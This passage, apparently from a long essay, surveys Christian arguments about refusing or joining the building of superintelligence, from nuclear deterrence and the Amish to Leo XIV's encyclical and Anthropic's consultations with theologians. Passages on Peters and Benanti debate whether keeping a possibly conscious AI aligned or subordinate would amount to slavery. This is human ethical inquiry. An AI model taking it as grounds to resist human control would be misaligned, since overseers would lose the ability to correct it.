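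They gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Deterrence could serve only to stop others from using nuclear weapons, which ruled out plans for fighting and winning a nuclear war. A country could have enough weapons to deter an attack but should not seek superiority. Deterrence also had to be a step towards disarmament, as John Paul II had told the United Nations the year before.

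The bishops also held that it is wrong even to intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy of deterrence. American officials assured them that the United States did not target civilians as such. But the bishops learned that the war plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow, and officials admitted that a large exchange aimed only at military targets might kill about as many people as one aimed at cities. Under the doctrine of double effect, those deaths could count as side effects, but the bishops replied that the deaths would be far out of proportion to anything a war could achieve.

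Even if deterrence were certain to keep the peace for good, with no nuclear weapon ever fired and no accidents, the bishops' position implies that the threat would still be wrong if it depended on a sincere readiness to burn cities. Leaders would be intending mass murder, even though they never committed it. This is as clear a case of principled refusal as the nuclear debate offers. Leaders who were secretly bluffing would not intend mass murder, but the officers who would have to launch the missiles couldn't know that and would still have to be ready to obey. The bishops asked whether officials, soldiers or the citizens they defend take part in the threat, which is a hard question.

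However, this argument is against a certain intention more than against a machine, and the bishops did not use it to condemn possession of the weapons outright. Some people had urged them to, because any use of them, or an accident, could escalate into a catastrophe. The bishops answered that this required highly technical judgements about hypothetical events. In an earlier statement, quoted in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, they had said that if hope of successful negotiations disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession as well as use.

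In *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security*, the bishops reported that by 1993 some Catholics wanted them to withdraw their acceptance of nuclear deterrence, because the Soviet threat had ended and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to give up their weapons. According to the Jesuit magazine America, Pope Benedict XVI in 2006 called the nuclear states' settled reliance on deterrence "completely fallacious". In November 2017 Pope Francis said of nuclear weapons that "their very possession, is to be firmly condemned", in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*. *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* (Davenport, 2017) reported that this was the first time he had condemned possession so firmly.

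Francis's reasons for this were the catastrophic effects of any use of nuclear weapons, the risk of an accidental detonation, and the "mentality of fear" that the weapons serve. The first two would disappear if everyone knew that nobody would ever use the weapons and that none would go off by accident. The third might not, since a peace based on terror seems a poor kind of peace even if it lasts. But if owning the weapons had always been intrinsically evil, John Paul II would have been wrong to accept it on any conditions. The simpler explanation for the change is that the Church tolerated the weapons as a step towards disarmament, and disarmament did not come.

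Leo XIV, Francis's successor, has kept the same position. Newsday (2025) reported that he attacked the "irrationality" of nuclear deterrence in his first peace message. On 1 May 2026 the Holy See, which represents the pope in diplomacy, called on every state to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Four days later Leo told reporters that the Church had spoken out against all nuclear weapons for years, "so there is no doubt on that point", according to The Tablet's *Church against 'all nuclear weapons' says Leo after latest Trump claims* (2026). The Church's position was much less clear in 1983. The Vatican may yet explain whether possession is evil in itself. The USCCB (2025), the American bishops' conference, reported that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, said in June 2025 that the Vatican had prepared a document on the subject.

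Nuclear weapons ought to be the easiest technology to condemn in this way, because governments design them for a use that the Church regards as murder. Yet popes and bishops took decades to condemn possession, and most of the reasons they gave concern danger. The argument is much weaker against a machine that cures disease, because it is not designed for any forbidden use. It applies better to autonomous weapons. Francis said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, an objection that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

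### The golden calf

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. It warns that putting something people have made in the place of God is idolatry, and among the passages it cites is the story of the golden calf. In that story, from the book of Exodus, the Israelites worship a calf that Aaron makes from their earrings while Moses is up Mount Sinai. *Antiqua et Nova* says AI may be more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths but could not speak. It adds that people who looked up to AI as a greater being would really be worshipping humanity, and would become slaves to their own work.

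This could be read as condemning the machine itself or only people's attitude toward it. The authors go on to say that AI can serve humanity and the common good, as long as people never ascribe undue worth to it. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, an article in the Vatican's newspaper, likewise takes their first lesson to be that AI is a tool that performs tasks but does not think. *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), from *Inside the Vatican*, gives a stronger reading, in which the search for artificial intelligence itself risks becoming idolatry, though the writer repeats the word "risks" for emphasis.

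The Bible mostly supports the milder reading. A few chapters after the calf, the Israelites bring more gold jewellery, this time for the tent where they will worship God, and nobody objects. The story of the bronze serpent is closer to the case of a healing machine. Moses makes the serpent at God's command, so that people dying of snakebite can look at it and live. Centuries later, King Hezekiah breaks it to pieces because people have started burning incense to it. Moses was not wrong to make the serpent, and it saved lives, but Hezekiah still thinks the people are better off without it.

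A Christian could take the same view of superintelligence and refuse to build it because people would end up worshipping it. The case for refusal would then depend on that prediction being correct. The Christian may reply that a world of healthy people who worship a machine is not a good outcome. John Paul II quotes Jesus's question about what it profits anyone to gain the whole world and forfeit their life. But this reply, like the appeal to the loss of self-government, is an objection to the outcome.

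The argument becomes a matter of principle when the work itself is an act of worship. In 2017 the press reported that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, had founded a religious organisation called Way of the Future to promote a godhead based on AI. A Christian could not write software for that purpose, even if the software did nothing but good, just as a Christian could not burn incense to the emperor. Very few AI projects are like this. An engineer who builds a system to read X-rays isn't worshipping anything, and someone who hopes that superintelligence will end all suffering may have misplaced their hope without having made an idol.

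In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican also holds that only a human person can be morally responsible, and quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who called it unworthy to transfer responsibility from people to a machine. If that is right, a machine can't answer for its decisions as a minister can, so citizens who gave a machine the last word on public affairs would be abandoning a duty, even if it ruled well. This is a better reason for refusal than the golden calf, and a non-believer could accept it. It would still allow the team to build the medical half of its machine.

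### Playing God

In the 1960s geneticists began to discuss redesigning the human species. One of them, Hermann Muller, feared that harmful mutations were building up and that humanity would slowly decline unless couples used sperm from carefully chosen donors. Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, answered him in *Fabricated Man* (1970). He wrote that people ought not to play God before they learn to be human, and that they won't do so once they have learned.

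Ramsey thought that God had joined the making of children to the love between husband and wife, so producing children in other ways would be wrong even if the children were healthy. He also rejected the idea that people must secure the future of the species by whatever means it takes. Jews and Christians, he argued, are no more bound to succeed in preventing genetic decline than to keep the sun from cooling. On this view, people play God when they treat the final result of history as their responsibility and let that responsibility override every limit on what they may do.

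Ramsey's argument does hold even if the outcome would be good, because it denies that we may secure that outcome by any means whatever. It also puts him at odds with Jonas, who thought our first duty was to keep humanity in existence. But the argument works only if there is already a limit on which means are permissible. Ramsey found one in his view of marriage and parenthood, which most people outside his tradition and many within it don't share. Anyone who uses his argument against superintelligence has to say which limit its builders would cross.

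Without such a limit, the phrase "playing God" means almost nothing. David Hume argued in an eighteenth-century essay on suicide that if it is wrong to interfere with God's decisions about when people die, then it is also wrong to step out of the way of a falling stone. Doctors who treat infections also change who lives and who dies. *Splicing Life* (1982), a report by an American presidential commission on bioethics, examined religious leaders' warnings about playing God with genes. It concluded that genetic engineering called for responsibility but need not be banned as a power that humans should never possess.

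The theologian Allen Verhey was more sympathetic to the phrase "playing God". In a 1995 article he suggested that it invokes a perspective on the world instead of stating a principle, and that Christians might even play God in a good sense, as children play at being their parents, by healing the sick and looking after the poor. That would be an argument for building superintelligence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the phrase's appeal differently. He argued that much of morality depends on the line between what people choose and what happens to them, so a technology that moves this line leaves them unsure what they are responsible for. He thought it would be cowardly to turn back for that reason. His explanation fits superintelligence well, but this uncertainty is a reason to think harder, and it doesn't show that anyone has done wrong.

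The charge of playing God has more substance if it means creating a mind. The fear of doing so also appears in the Jewish legend of the golem, a servant made of clay. In *Creatures and creators*, a short paper in *Religious Studies*, Brecka (2025) argues that creating artificial general intelligence would bring humanity closer to God's position as creator than anything it has done before. Philosophers of religion have long asked why a good creator would make a world with so much suffering in it, whether creating someone gives a right to command them, and what creators and creatures owe each other. If AI systems turn out to matter morally, people will have to answer such questions about their own role as creators.

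Suppose that the team's machine can suffer or be frustrated, and that the team made it to serve people for ever without pay or the right to leave. Everyone is healthier and better governed, and the machine's existence is on balance worth having, so by an ordinary count of benefits the outcome is good for all concerned. But a child born into slavery may also have a life worth living, and the owner can't defend himself by saying that the child would not otherwise exist. Slavery is on John Paul II's list, so Romans 3:8 would apply here. The team might answer that the machine wants to serve, but that is less reassuring if the team gave it that wish.

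All of this depends on whether a machine can be wronged, and nobody currently knows how to settle that. The Vatican would presumably say that it can't, since it regards AI as a pale reflection of humanity that lacks many of the capabilities specific to human life. A person who refuses because the machine might be a slave is guarding against committing a wrong rather than against a bad result, but is still making a judgement under uncertainty. The objection would also no longer apply if the team could make a machine with no experiences.

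### Choosing not to do all one can

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a law professor at Bordeaux and lay member of the French Reformed Church, made the most thorough Christian case against the technological way of life. The Vichy government dismissed him from an earlier post in 1940, and he found false papers for Jews during the occupation. His best-known book is *The Technological Society* (1954). The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes what he called "technique" as the whole complex of rationally ordered methods, which includes management systems and advertising campaigns as well as engines.

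In *Theology of Technique*, Rognon (2024) explains that Ellul thought technique had escaped human control. In Ellul's view, each innovation makes the next one necessary, and neither politics nor morality can change technique's course. The physicist Dennis Gabor summed up this attitude in what is now called Gabor's law, that whatever can be done technically will be done. The law is a broader version of the older chemist's argument to George and would excuse just as much.

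Ellul's response was an ethic of "non-power", which differs from powerlessness because it means choosing not to do something one is able to do. His model was Jesus, who declined to call on legions of angels when soldiers came to arrest him and stayed on the cross when onlookers told him to come down. Rognon gives everyday examples, such as driving more slowly or refusing to compete with colleagues.

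Ellul contrasted non-power with non-violence, which he thought had become a tactic because activists kept pointing out that Gandhi's methods worked. This argument implied that they would take up violence if it worked better. Ellul admitted that non-power is not efficient, and said this is why it is the only real criticism of a society that judges everything by results. On this view, a good outcome can't settle whether to build a technology, because Christians need to be freed from the habit of deciding everything by outcomes.

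He did not keep to this consistently. Rognon also quotes him as saying that "only non-power has a chance to save the world", which sounds like a claim that it works. Rognon says that in practice non-power means not pursuing every possible innovation when we are uncertain of the effects. That is ordinary precaution, which no longer applies once the effects are known.

A more serious difficulty is that refusing to build a cure gives up other people's lives. Ellul said that non-power means refusing to do all one can even to defend one's own life, and people may admire someone who gives up their own life in this way. But Jesus, who didn't save himself, spent much of his time healing others. In Rognon's account, which allows for this healing, the miracles Jesus refused to perform were those that would only have displayed his power, and Christians should choose among the things they can do by asking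 which are connected to life and love. A machine that cured leukaemia would easily pass that test, but one that ruled the world might not, even if it ruled well.

In the Gospels, the devil meets Jesus in the wilderness and offers him all the kingdoms of the world if he will worship him. Jesus refuses, although Christians can hardly doubt that he would have governed them better than anyone else. His refusal is also a refusal of idolatry. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Dostoevsky has a Spanish inquisitor reproach Jesus for turning down this power, which he could have used to give everyone bread and universal peace. The inquisitor says Jesus instead left people their freedom, which only a strong few can bear, and millions of weaker people have suffered as a result. Jesus answers only with a kiss. The reply is moving, but anyone who refuses on behalf of the weak should also give them an argument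 for refusing.

Ellul is also little help to an engineer deciding which jobs to turn down. He held that because technique is a single system, using one particular technique well "does not much matter" (International Jacques Ellul Society, *Ellul and Technique*). By the same reasoning, declining to work on one particular machine can't matter much either. In an interview with the ethicist David Gill (*Jacques Ellul*, 1984), Ellul mentioned a group of Christian bankers and stockbrokers he was advising in Paris, and said it would be very difficult to tell them that a Christian should not be a stockbroker. He preferred to have theologians explain what the Bible says and let each profession work out what to do, which doctors and nurses had found easier than bankers did.

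The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner who converted to Orthodox Christianity, revived much of this case in *Against the Machine* (2025). His "Machine" resembles Ellul's technique but also includes money, the state and the modern cult of the self. He thinks the Machine uproots people from their places, their past and their faith, and he suspects that a spiritual power may be acting through AI. He offers more practical advice than Ellul about how to live, suggesting that some people can stay inside the system and set firm limits on what they will use, while others can leave it as far as they are able.

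Most of Kingsnorth's complaints would not apply to a technology that left people rooted, prayerful and free. His suspicion about spiritual powers might still apply, since it would be wrong to bargain with a demon even if the results were good. But that suspicion gives people who don't believe in such powers no reason to refuse, and Christians who do believe in them would still need a way to tell which machines those powers are involved in.

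### How the Amish decide

The Amish have long practised together what Kingsnorth recommends. They descend from the Anabaptists, Protestants who broke with the state churches in the sixteenth century. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who did research among the Amish for decades, found that they judge each device by what it is likely to do to the community and don't regard technology as evil in itself. Outsiders often suppose, wrongly, that they reject everything invented after some date.

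Each Amish church district has its own set of mostly unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*. Members reaffirm it twice a year, before communion, and nobody takes communion until they are at peace with it. Often somebody simply starts using a new device. Neighbours and ministers watch what happens, and the district then tolerates it, restricts it or asks the owner to get rid of it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) reports 421,200 people in 3,285 districts, or about 128 people per district, including children, so everyone affected can meet in one room.

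Most Amish won't own cars, because cars would scatter families and let people live far from their congregation, but they will pay a neighbour to drive them to hospital. Many districts keep the telephone out of the house, where it would interrupt meals and replace visits, and put it in a shed that several families share. They refuse grid electricity but run tools on batteries, diesel engines or compressed air. When dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk tanks, the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, agreed to diesel-powered cooling but would not allow milk collection on Sundays. Amish carpenters in the same county helped build a clinic that uses advanced genetics to treat inherited diseases in Amish children.

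These decisions are less like principled refusal than they first appear, because the Amish refuse the car for its effects. If a car somehow brought neighbours closer together, the objection would no longer apply. The Amish differ from non-Amish people mainly in what they count as a good result and in letting the district decide instead of each buyer. Their practice is still a small-scale counterexample to Gabor's law, since they could have televisions and don't.

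It also shows that a community can keep up refusal for generations without dying out. The Amish population has grown 32% since 2017, according to Elizabethtown College, and 43 new settlements appeared in the past year. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders join, and researchers at Penn State found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years.

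The retention rate is decent evidence, though not proof, that Amish life is worth living, since the Amish are baptised as adults and have to choose it. Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. A young person who leaves the community has to find work with that education while living apart from almost everyone they know. Those who stay may also, like L. A. Paul's vampires, have preferences formed by the life they are judging, and so may people who grew up with smartphones.

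Critics also complain that the Amish depend on a society that did not refuse. Other people train the surgeons, drive the cars, manufacture the diesel engines and, since the Amish are pacifists, serve in the army. If everyone had lived as the Amish do, there would be no genetics for the clinic to use. This is true, and it shows that the Amish way of life is not a model for all of humanity, but it is weaker as a charge of unfairness. The Amish pay for their medical care and pay income and property taxes, though the law exempts many of them from Social Security, whose benefits they don't claim. They have never said that others may not own cars, and they no more exploit people who do than a childless monk exploits parents.

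The objection does count against a refuser who wants to stop everyone else. The Amish can give up cars and still reach a hospital quickly because their neighbours still drive. If a government banned a medical superintelligence for everyone, refusers would have no neighbours who could use it to provide the cure.

The Amish also rely on being able to keep a technology at a distance. Outside pressures already limit this, as when dairies demanded refrigerated tanks. A district could let its members take medicines that a superintelligence had found and still keep the computer out of their homes, but it could not keep out a government.

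## How have Christian thinkers argued for taking part?

The Amish can refuse cars partly because their neighbours, many of them also Christians, drive. Most churches have never asked their members to avoid new devices. Their theologians usually teach that God gave people the ability to make things and wants them to use it. That argument is broad enough to support building almost anything, so Christians who favour taking part in AI also have to say which machines they think people should build.

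### Gardeners, servants and co-creators

In the second chapter of Genesis, God puts the first man in a garden "to till it and keep it". Tilling changes the land and keeping it means protecting it, so a gardener who never dug would disobey half of the command, and so would one who exhausted the soil. Christians who want more technology and those who want less can both quote this verse, but it doesn't settle how much technology to adopt.

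In Jesus's parable of the talents, a master goes abroad and leaves money with three servants. Two trade with it and double it. The third is afraid, so he buries his share and later returns all of it. The master calls him wicked and lazy and throws him out. An engineer who leaves a rare skill unused could take the parable as a rebuke.

The parable is a poor guide to gambling, though. No servant in it trades and loses everything, so we never learn what the master would have thought of one who did. The master also chose to hand over his own money, whereas nobody has handed AI companies eight billion lives. He even tells the third servant that the servant could have left the money with the bankers to earn interest, which sounds more like building narrow medical tools than launching a superintelligence.

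In *The Human Factor* (1993), the American Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner called human beings "created co-creators". They are creatures because they did not make themselves and depend on God and on the natural world that produced them. But they are also free to bring new things into being, and Hefner thought God made them for this purpose, which directly answers the charge of playing God. Hefner also held that they should use this freedom to bring about the future that is most wholesome for the nature they came from, including the rest of humanity.

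Patheos' *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023) extends Hefner's idea to machines that might be creative, and might take over running the world and make people obsolete. Hefner's standard would count against building such machines if obsolescence is bad for people, and perhaps in favour if it isn't. Co-creation is therefore mostly an argument about outcomes, which gives Christians a reason to build what will turn out well but doesn't answer the objection that the builders did not consult anyone.

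Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was leading through life and human thought to a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point, and that scientific research was part of this movement. In a 1946 essay on the atomic bomb, he dismissed people who thought the physicists should have suppressed their discovery. He held that everyone had a duty to pursue knowledge and action as far as possible, and that no force on earth could stop human thought anyway.

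Teilhard's claim that nothing could stop human thought amounts to Gabor's law, and if it were true, nobody would need the duty. The duty is also too strong, because taken literally it would require doctors to run any experiment that taught them something, even on prisoners who had refused. Teilhard can't have meant that, so he needed some limit on research, and it is hard to see how he could have found one in the direction of evolution.

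### Could a machine be a neighbour?

Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian and emeritus professor in Berkeley, hesitates to refuse for a more unusual reason. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, Peters (2025) suggests that if governments allowed AI only as a tool, people might be safer but might never learn whether a machine could become a self.

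He defines a self as a centre of consciousness that views the world from its own perspective, sets goals and reasons about how to reach them. He lists seven marks of intelligence, including problem-solving, self-reflection and judgement, and thinks intelligence requires selfhood. He also accepts Kant's view that a person is an end and never merely a means. If a machine became a self, people might therefore owe it the respect they owe each other, and forcing it to stay aligned with their wishes might amount to slavery.

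Peters doubted in 2025 that existing systems could develop this way, because he thought language models only completed sentences using statistics. That is now a poor description of what they can do, since Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Hindustan Times. But problem-solving is only one of his seven marks, and a correct proof doesn't show that the system has a point of view.

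The theologians he discusses disagree about whether any machine could have one. Noreen Herzfeld, who is also a computer scientist, calls it a category error to treat AI as a person. Marius Dorobantu, a Romanian Orthodox theologian, says it is "a big if" whether authentic selves can exist without biological life. If they can, he thinks Christians should rejoice at having new neighbours to love.

Peters leaves open whether it would be worse never to find out or to find out and become slavers. I think the second is worse. If nobody builds such a machine, a fascinating question goes unanswered but no machine is wronged, whereas building one and putting it to work may create a victim. So his argument is a better reason for caution than for building. It is also a problem for Christians who want AI to remain a tool for ever, since they have to assume that the tool will never be a person.

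### Babel and Nehemiah

For Catholics, the most authoritative treatment of taking part is Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Indian Express' *Did Pope Leo’s AI encyclical give Anthropic a legitimacy boost* reports that he signed it on 15 May 2026, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. He presented it at the Vatican ten days later.

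In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, the people of Babel start a city with a tower reaching to heaven, hoping to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their language so that they can't go on. In the book of Nehemiah, Jews who have returned from exile rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and one official's daughters each repair a stretch. The contrast is between two ways of building, and in paragraph 9 Leo denies that the choice is a "yes" or a "no" to technology.

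The story of Babel suits principled refusal surprisingly well, because God stops the builders out of concern that they will succeed. He says that after this, nothing people plan will be impossible for them. The builders speak one language and appear to agree, so nobody can object that they were not consulted. Nehemiah's neighbours bitterly opposed his wall around Jerusalem, but he built it with the king of Persia's permission and half of his men holding spears. Someone who applies these stories to AI can't tell the two projects apart just by counting who agreed. The difference must lie in what the builders wanted and how they shared the work.

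This makes it easy for AI companies to deceive themselves, because each can see itself as Nehemiah and its competitors as the builders of Babel. Leo is more helpful later, when he discusses the pace of development and who controls it.

In paragraph 106, Leo defends slowing down as a form of care. People who want to slow AI may still expect to use it, just as a driver who slows down near a school still intends to drive. But someone with cancer may have little reason to feel cared for when a cure arrives five years late. Leo's point is much more convincing for systems that nobody understands than for a drug that has already passed its trials.

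The encyclical's most important argument about refusal is in paragraph 107, where Leo argues that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what its morality will be. Suppose a company trained a model with excellent moral judgement and put it in charge of public affairs. Leo could still object that the model's values were not the company's to choose. This is a principled reason to refuse because it doesn't depend on the model doing harm. It would be somewhat weaker if billions of people had a real say in the model's values.

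Leo's best-known demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI should be "disarmed". According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, this means freeing AI from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", not rejecting it. Unlike a nuclear missile without its warhead, which is of little use, a disarmed AI could still read X-rays and translate letters. Developers, unlike torturers, can therefore do their work responsibly, so it makes sense for Leo to appeal to them directly, as he does in paragraph 111.

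### What would Leo refuse even if it worked?

Leo accepts technology in general but rejects some projects for reasons that would still apply if the result were good. Tangermann's *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican* quotes him as saying that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". A more accurate targeting system might kill fewer civilians, which would be an improvement, but it would not make an unjust war just. Leo also insists that humanity "must neither be replaced nor surpassed", as quoted in Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*.

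Under these principles, it is acceptable for the team's machine to cure disease, at least if the team shares the cures fairly, but not to run public affairs, even if it runs them better than people have. A worldwide vote on the machine's values might satisfy paragraph 107, but the machine would still have replaced citizens and their representatives.

It is harder to tell when a system that only advises a government has begun to replace it. A minister who always follows the machine's advice still holds office but no longer makes the decisions. Leo's principles explain what would be wrong with this, but officials and voters still have to notice when it is happening.

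His remedies are also more political than personal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he argues forcefully for government regulation and calls for a moral reassessment of the concentration of computing resources among companies and billionaires. Someone who agreed with him might campaign for tougher laws or turn down work on an autonomous weapon, but would have no reason to avoid AI altogether.

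### Tools but not masters

American evangelicals had made a similar distinction a year earlier, but were much less interested in slowing down. On 21 May 2025, a group of Christian leaders led by the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump. According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Moore had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. In the letter, published as Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the group urged the United States to win the AI race and said there was no alternative. They wanted the country to move fast on powerful tools for medicine and other everyday needs, but not to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

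The last few words make this refusal mainly contingent, because it would lapse if somebody learned to control such machines. The signatories also wrote that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary, a worry that could outlast the danger. But they didn't say whether that worry would be reason enough not to build a safe machine.

They also did not say what the country should do if it could win the race only by building the machine they feared. They wrote that victory must not come at any cost, so presumably the country should then accept defeat, but this is hard to reconcile with having no alternative to winning. Moore was clearer five months later, when he called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as too dangerous. Peters signed the letter, although he worries in his article that this kind of restriction would rule out machine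 selves.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on technology, combines conditions with absolute limits. He argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that nobody should develop superintelligence without sufficient oversight, a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and clear public consent. These conditions are close to those in the Statement on Superintelligence, and meeting them would remove that part of his objection. The American magazine Compact has presented him as saying simply that we must not proceed with building superintelligence, which is stronger than what he wrote.

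His other limits have no such conditions. AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and it must never make lethal decisions, whether in war, in the courts or in hospitals. People must also have a right to live free of AI. Together, these limits would allow a superintelligence that passed the tests and then did only what people told it. They would rule out the part of the team's machine that governs, however well it performed, because nobody could live free of a machine that governed them.

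Benanti's argument is weaker when he writes that AI systems can never have rights. He argues that only beings capable of duties and moral reflection can have them, but babies have rights and can't reflect on anything. He also thinks that no algorithm is likely to produce subjective experience, which may be true but is far from established. A reader commented below his article that it would be unwise to torture something just because one thinks it has no soul, and warned that believing machines lack a divine spark could lead people to underestimate what they can do. The warning seems right, since nobody knows which abilities, if any, require a soul.

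Other church leaders accept some uses of AI and warn against others. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) describes Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome who advises Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism. Baggot values having answers available at any hour, which no priest can offer, and sees a use for AI in translating the Bible. But he has also taught courses on the dangers of AI companions and counselled a mother whose son died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, fears that people in a crisis will talk to an artificial friend because it is easier than talking to a real one, and will become increasingly isolated.

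Most of these complaints, like the objections of the Amish, concern effects, and some wouldn't apply to a harmless companion. Baggot's objection about work, however, would apply even if everyone received a generous income. He says giving displaced workers money is not enough, because work matters for the personal growth and community ties it fosters as well as for what it produces. But the loss of work, like other losses within a good outcome, can't by itself justify refusing a cure on principle.

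These leaders have mostly asked for laws on AI instead of abstention from it. In November 2025, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress to oppose a measure that would override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, published the letter. Chow also reports that a network of religious leaders and policy writers helped shape the final text of a Senate bill on AI companions. John Litzler, who directs public policy for Texas Baptists, quoted Jesus's question about gaining the world and losing one's soul, but added that Christians are not against business or growth.

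### Religious advisers to AI companies

Some Christians have gone further and begun to help the companies directly. In late March 2026, Anthropic met about 15 religious thinkers to discuss how to make Claude good. As Scientific American explains, Anthropic trains Claude to criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles, which it calls Claude's constitution. The company can't write a rule for every situation, so it is trying to form something like a character disposed to act well, as religions have been trying to do with people for thousands of years.

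Greg Cootsona, who runs the organisation AI and Faith, recalled Anthropic's staff saying that these questions had become too big for them to answer alone. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. According to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026), executives were seeking advice from faith leaders by October, though some experts thought it wouldn't be so simple.

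Advisers at these meetings assume that the company will build the model, and they try to improve what it builds. Catholic moral theologians have long debated a version of this problem. If a man is determined to commit murder, may you advise him to rob his victim instead? Many thought you could, including Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, provided the man had already made up his mind. The adviser is then trying to reduce the evil, not recommending robbery.

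An adviser who thinks nobody should build superintelligence could defend helping Anthropic in the same way. The defence fails if the advice makes the company more willing or able to build it, for example by reassuring its staff, investors or customers. By the standard of paragraph 107, adding 15 theologians to the people who decide Claude's morality still leaves the decision to a small group.

It is also unclear how much effect the advice has had. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part in March, said everyone at his meeting was very interested in listening, but there was also a question of what to do with the information afterwards.

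### Does taking part give companies moral cover?

Chris Olah, an atheist and co-founder of Anthropic, was among the speakers when Leo presented his encyclical. Before the launch, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports, critics said the Vatican was tacitly endorsing a huge technology company. A few days after the launch, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

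The timing looks bad but proves little, because investors don't usually arrange such a sum in a few days. Tangermann has a better complaint, that Anthropic wants it both ways, building what it calls potentially dangerous models while asking the Vatican for more oversight. A company gains something from being seen with the pope whether or not it takes his advice.

Olah partly anticipated this in his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026). He said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he mentioned commercial and geopolitical pressure as well as pride and ambition. He asked for informed critics outside those incentives who would tell the companies when they were failing.

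This was unusually frank for someone in his position. But Olah also named three questions on which he most wanted the Church's help: how to share AI's gains with the global poor, how people can flourish alongside it, and what AI models are. His list did not include whether his company should be building AI. He said that leaders from many traditions shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", but someone who favours refusal would want to discuss whether it has to come.

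Insiders explained the invitation as a sign that the Church wanted to engage with people outside it, Hedges (2026) reports in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. The Vatican was also not drawn into the subject by Anthropic. It had invited prominent technologists to discuss AI ethics as early as 2016, which led to annual closed-door talks in Rome called the Minerva Dialogues, according to Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026). The Catholic theologian Charles Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, gives another reason to keep talking, arguing that many people at AI companies share the Church's vision of humanity.

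Green also defended the choice of Olah, saying in a comment reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* that of everyone in the industry, Olah was probably the right person. He also rejects the charge that Anthropic's own meetings were "ethics washing", using religion to improve its reputation, and says the company seemed sincere. He attended the meetings, so he knows more about this than most critics, but he also has a stake in their having been worthwhile.

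Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to try to judge whether executives mean what they say. She suggests looking at what they do and at the incentives their business creates. This is a better test because sincere people can still give a harmful project a good name, and a company could adopt good advice even if it is insincere.

By that test, the best evidence for the Vatican is its disagreement with Olah. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that he considered withdrawing Anthropic from the launch after reading the encyclical's position on AI. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, recounts a New York Times report that Olah objected to the encyclical's account of machine consciousness, and says that the pope kept to his position. Leo had written that AI doesn't undergo experiences or feel joy or pain. Olah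 still spoke at the launch, and said that his team kept finding internal states in its models that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief.

So the Church didn't change its teaching to suit its guest, and he didn't pretend to agree with it. That counts against the fear that companies had captured the Vatican, though Hale adds that Anthropic then lobbied the pope's advisers. It does less to answer the worry that religious involvement gives companies cover, since far more people will have seen the handshake than followed an argument about consciousness. Religious advisers could reduce that problem by publishing their recommendations and how the company responds. If a company insisted on keeping their criticisms private, the advisers would have a good reason to leave.

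### Is building a duty?

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Many are not religious, but some Christians think their faith requires something similar. The Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all the dead, because children owe this to the parents who gave them life. The Christian Transhumanist Association says that Christ calls people to a mission that includes working against illness, hunger, oppression and death.

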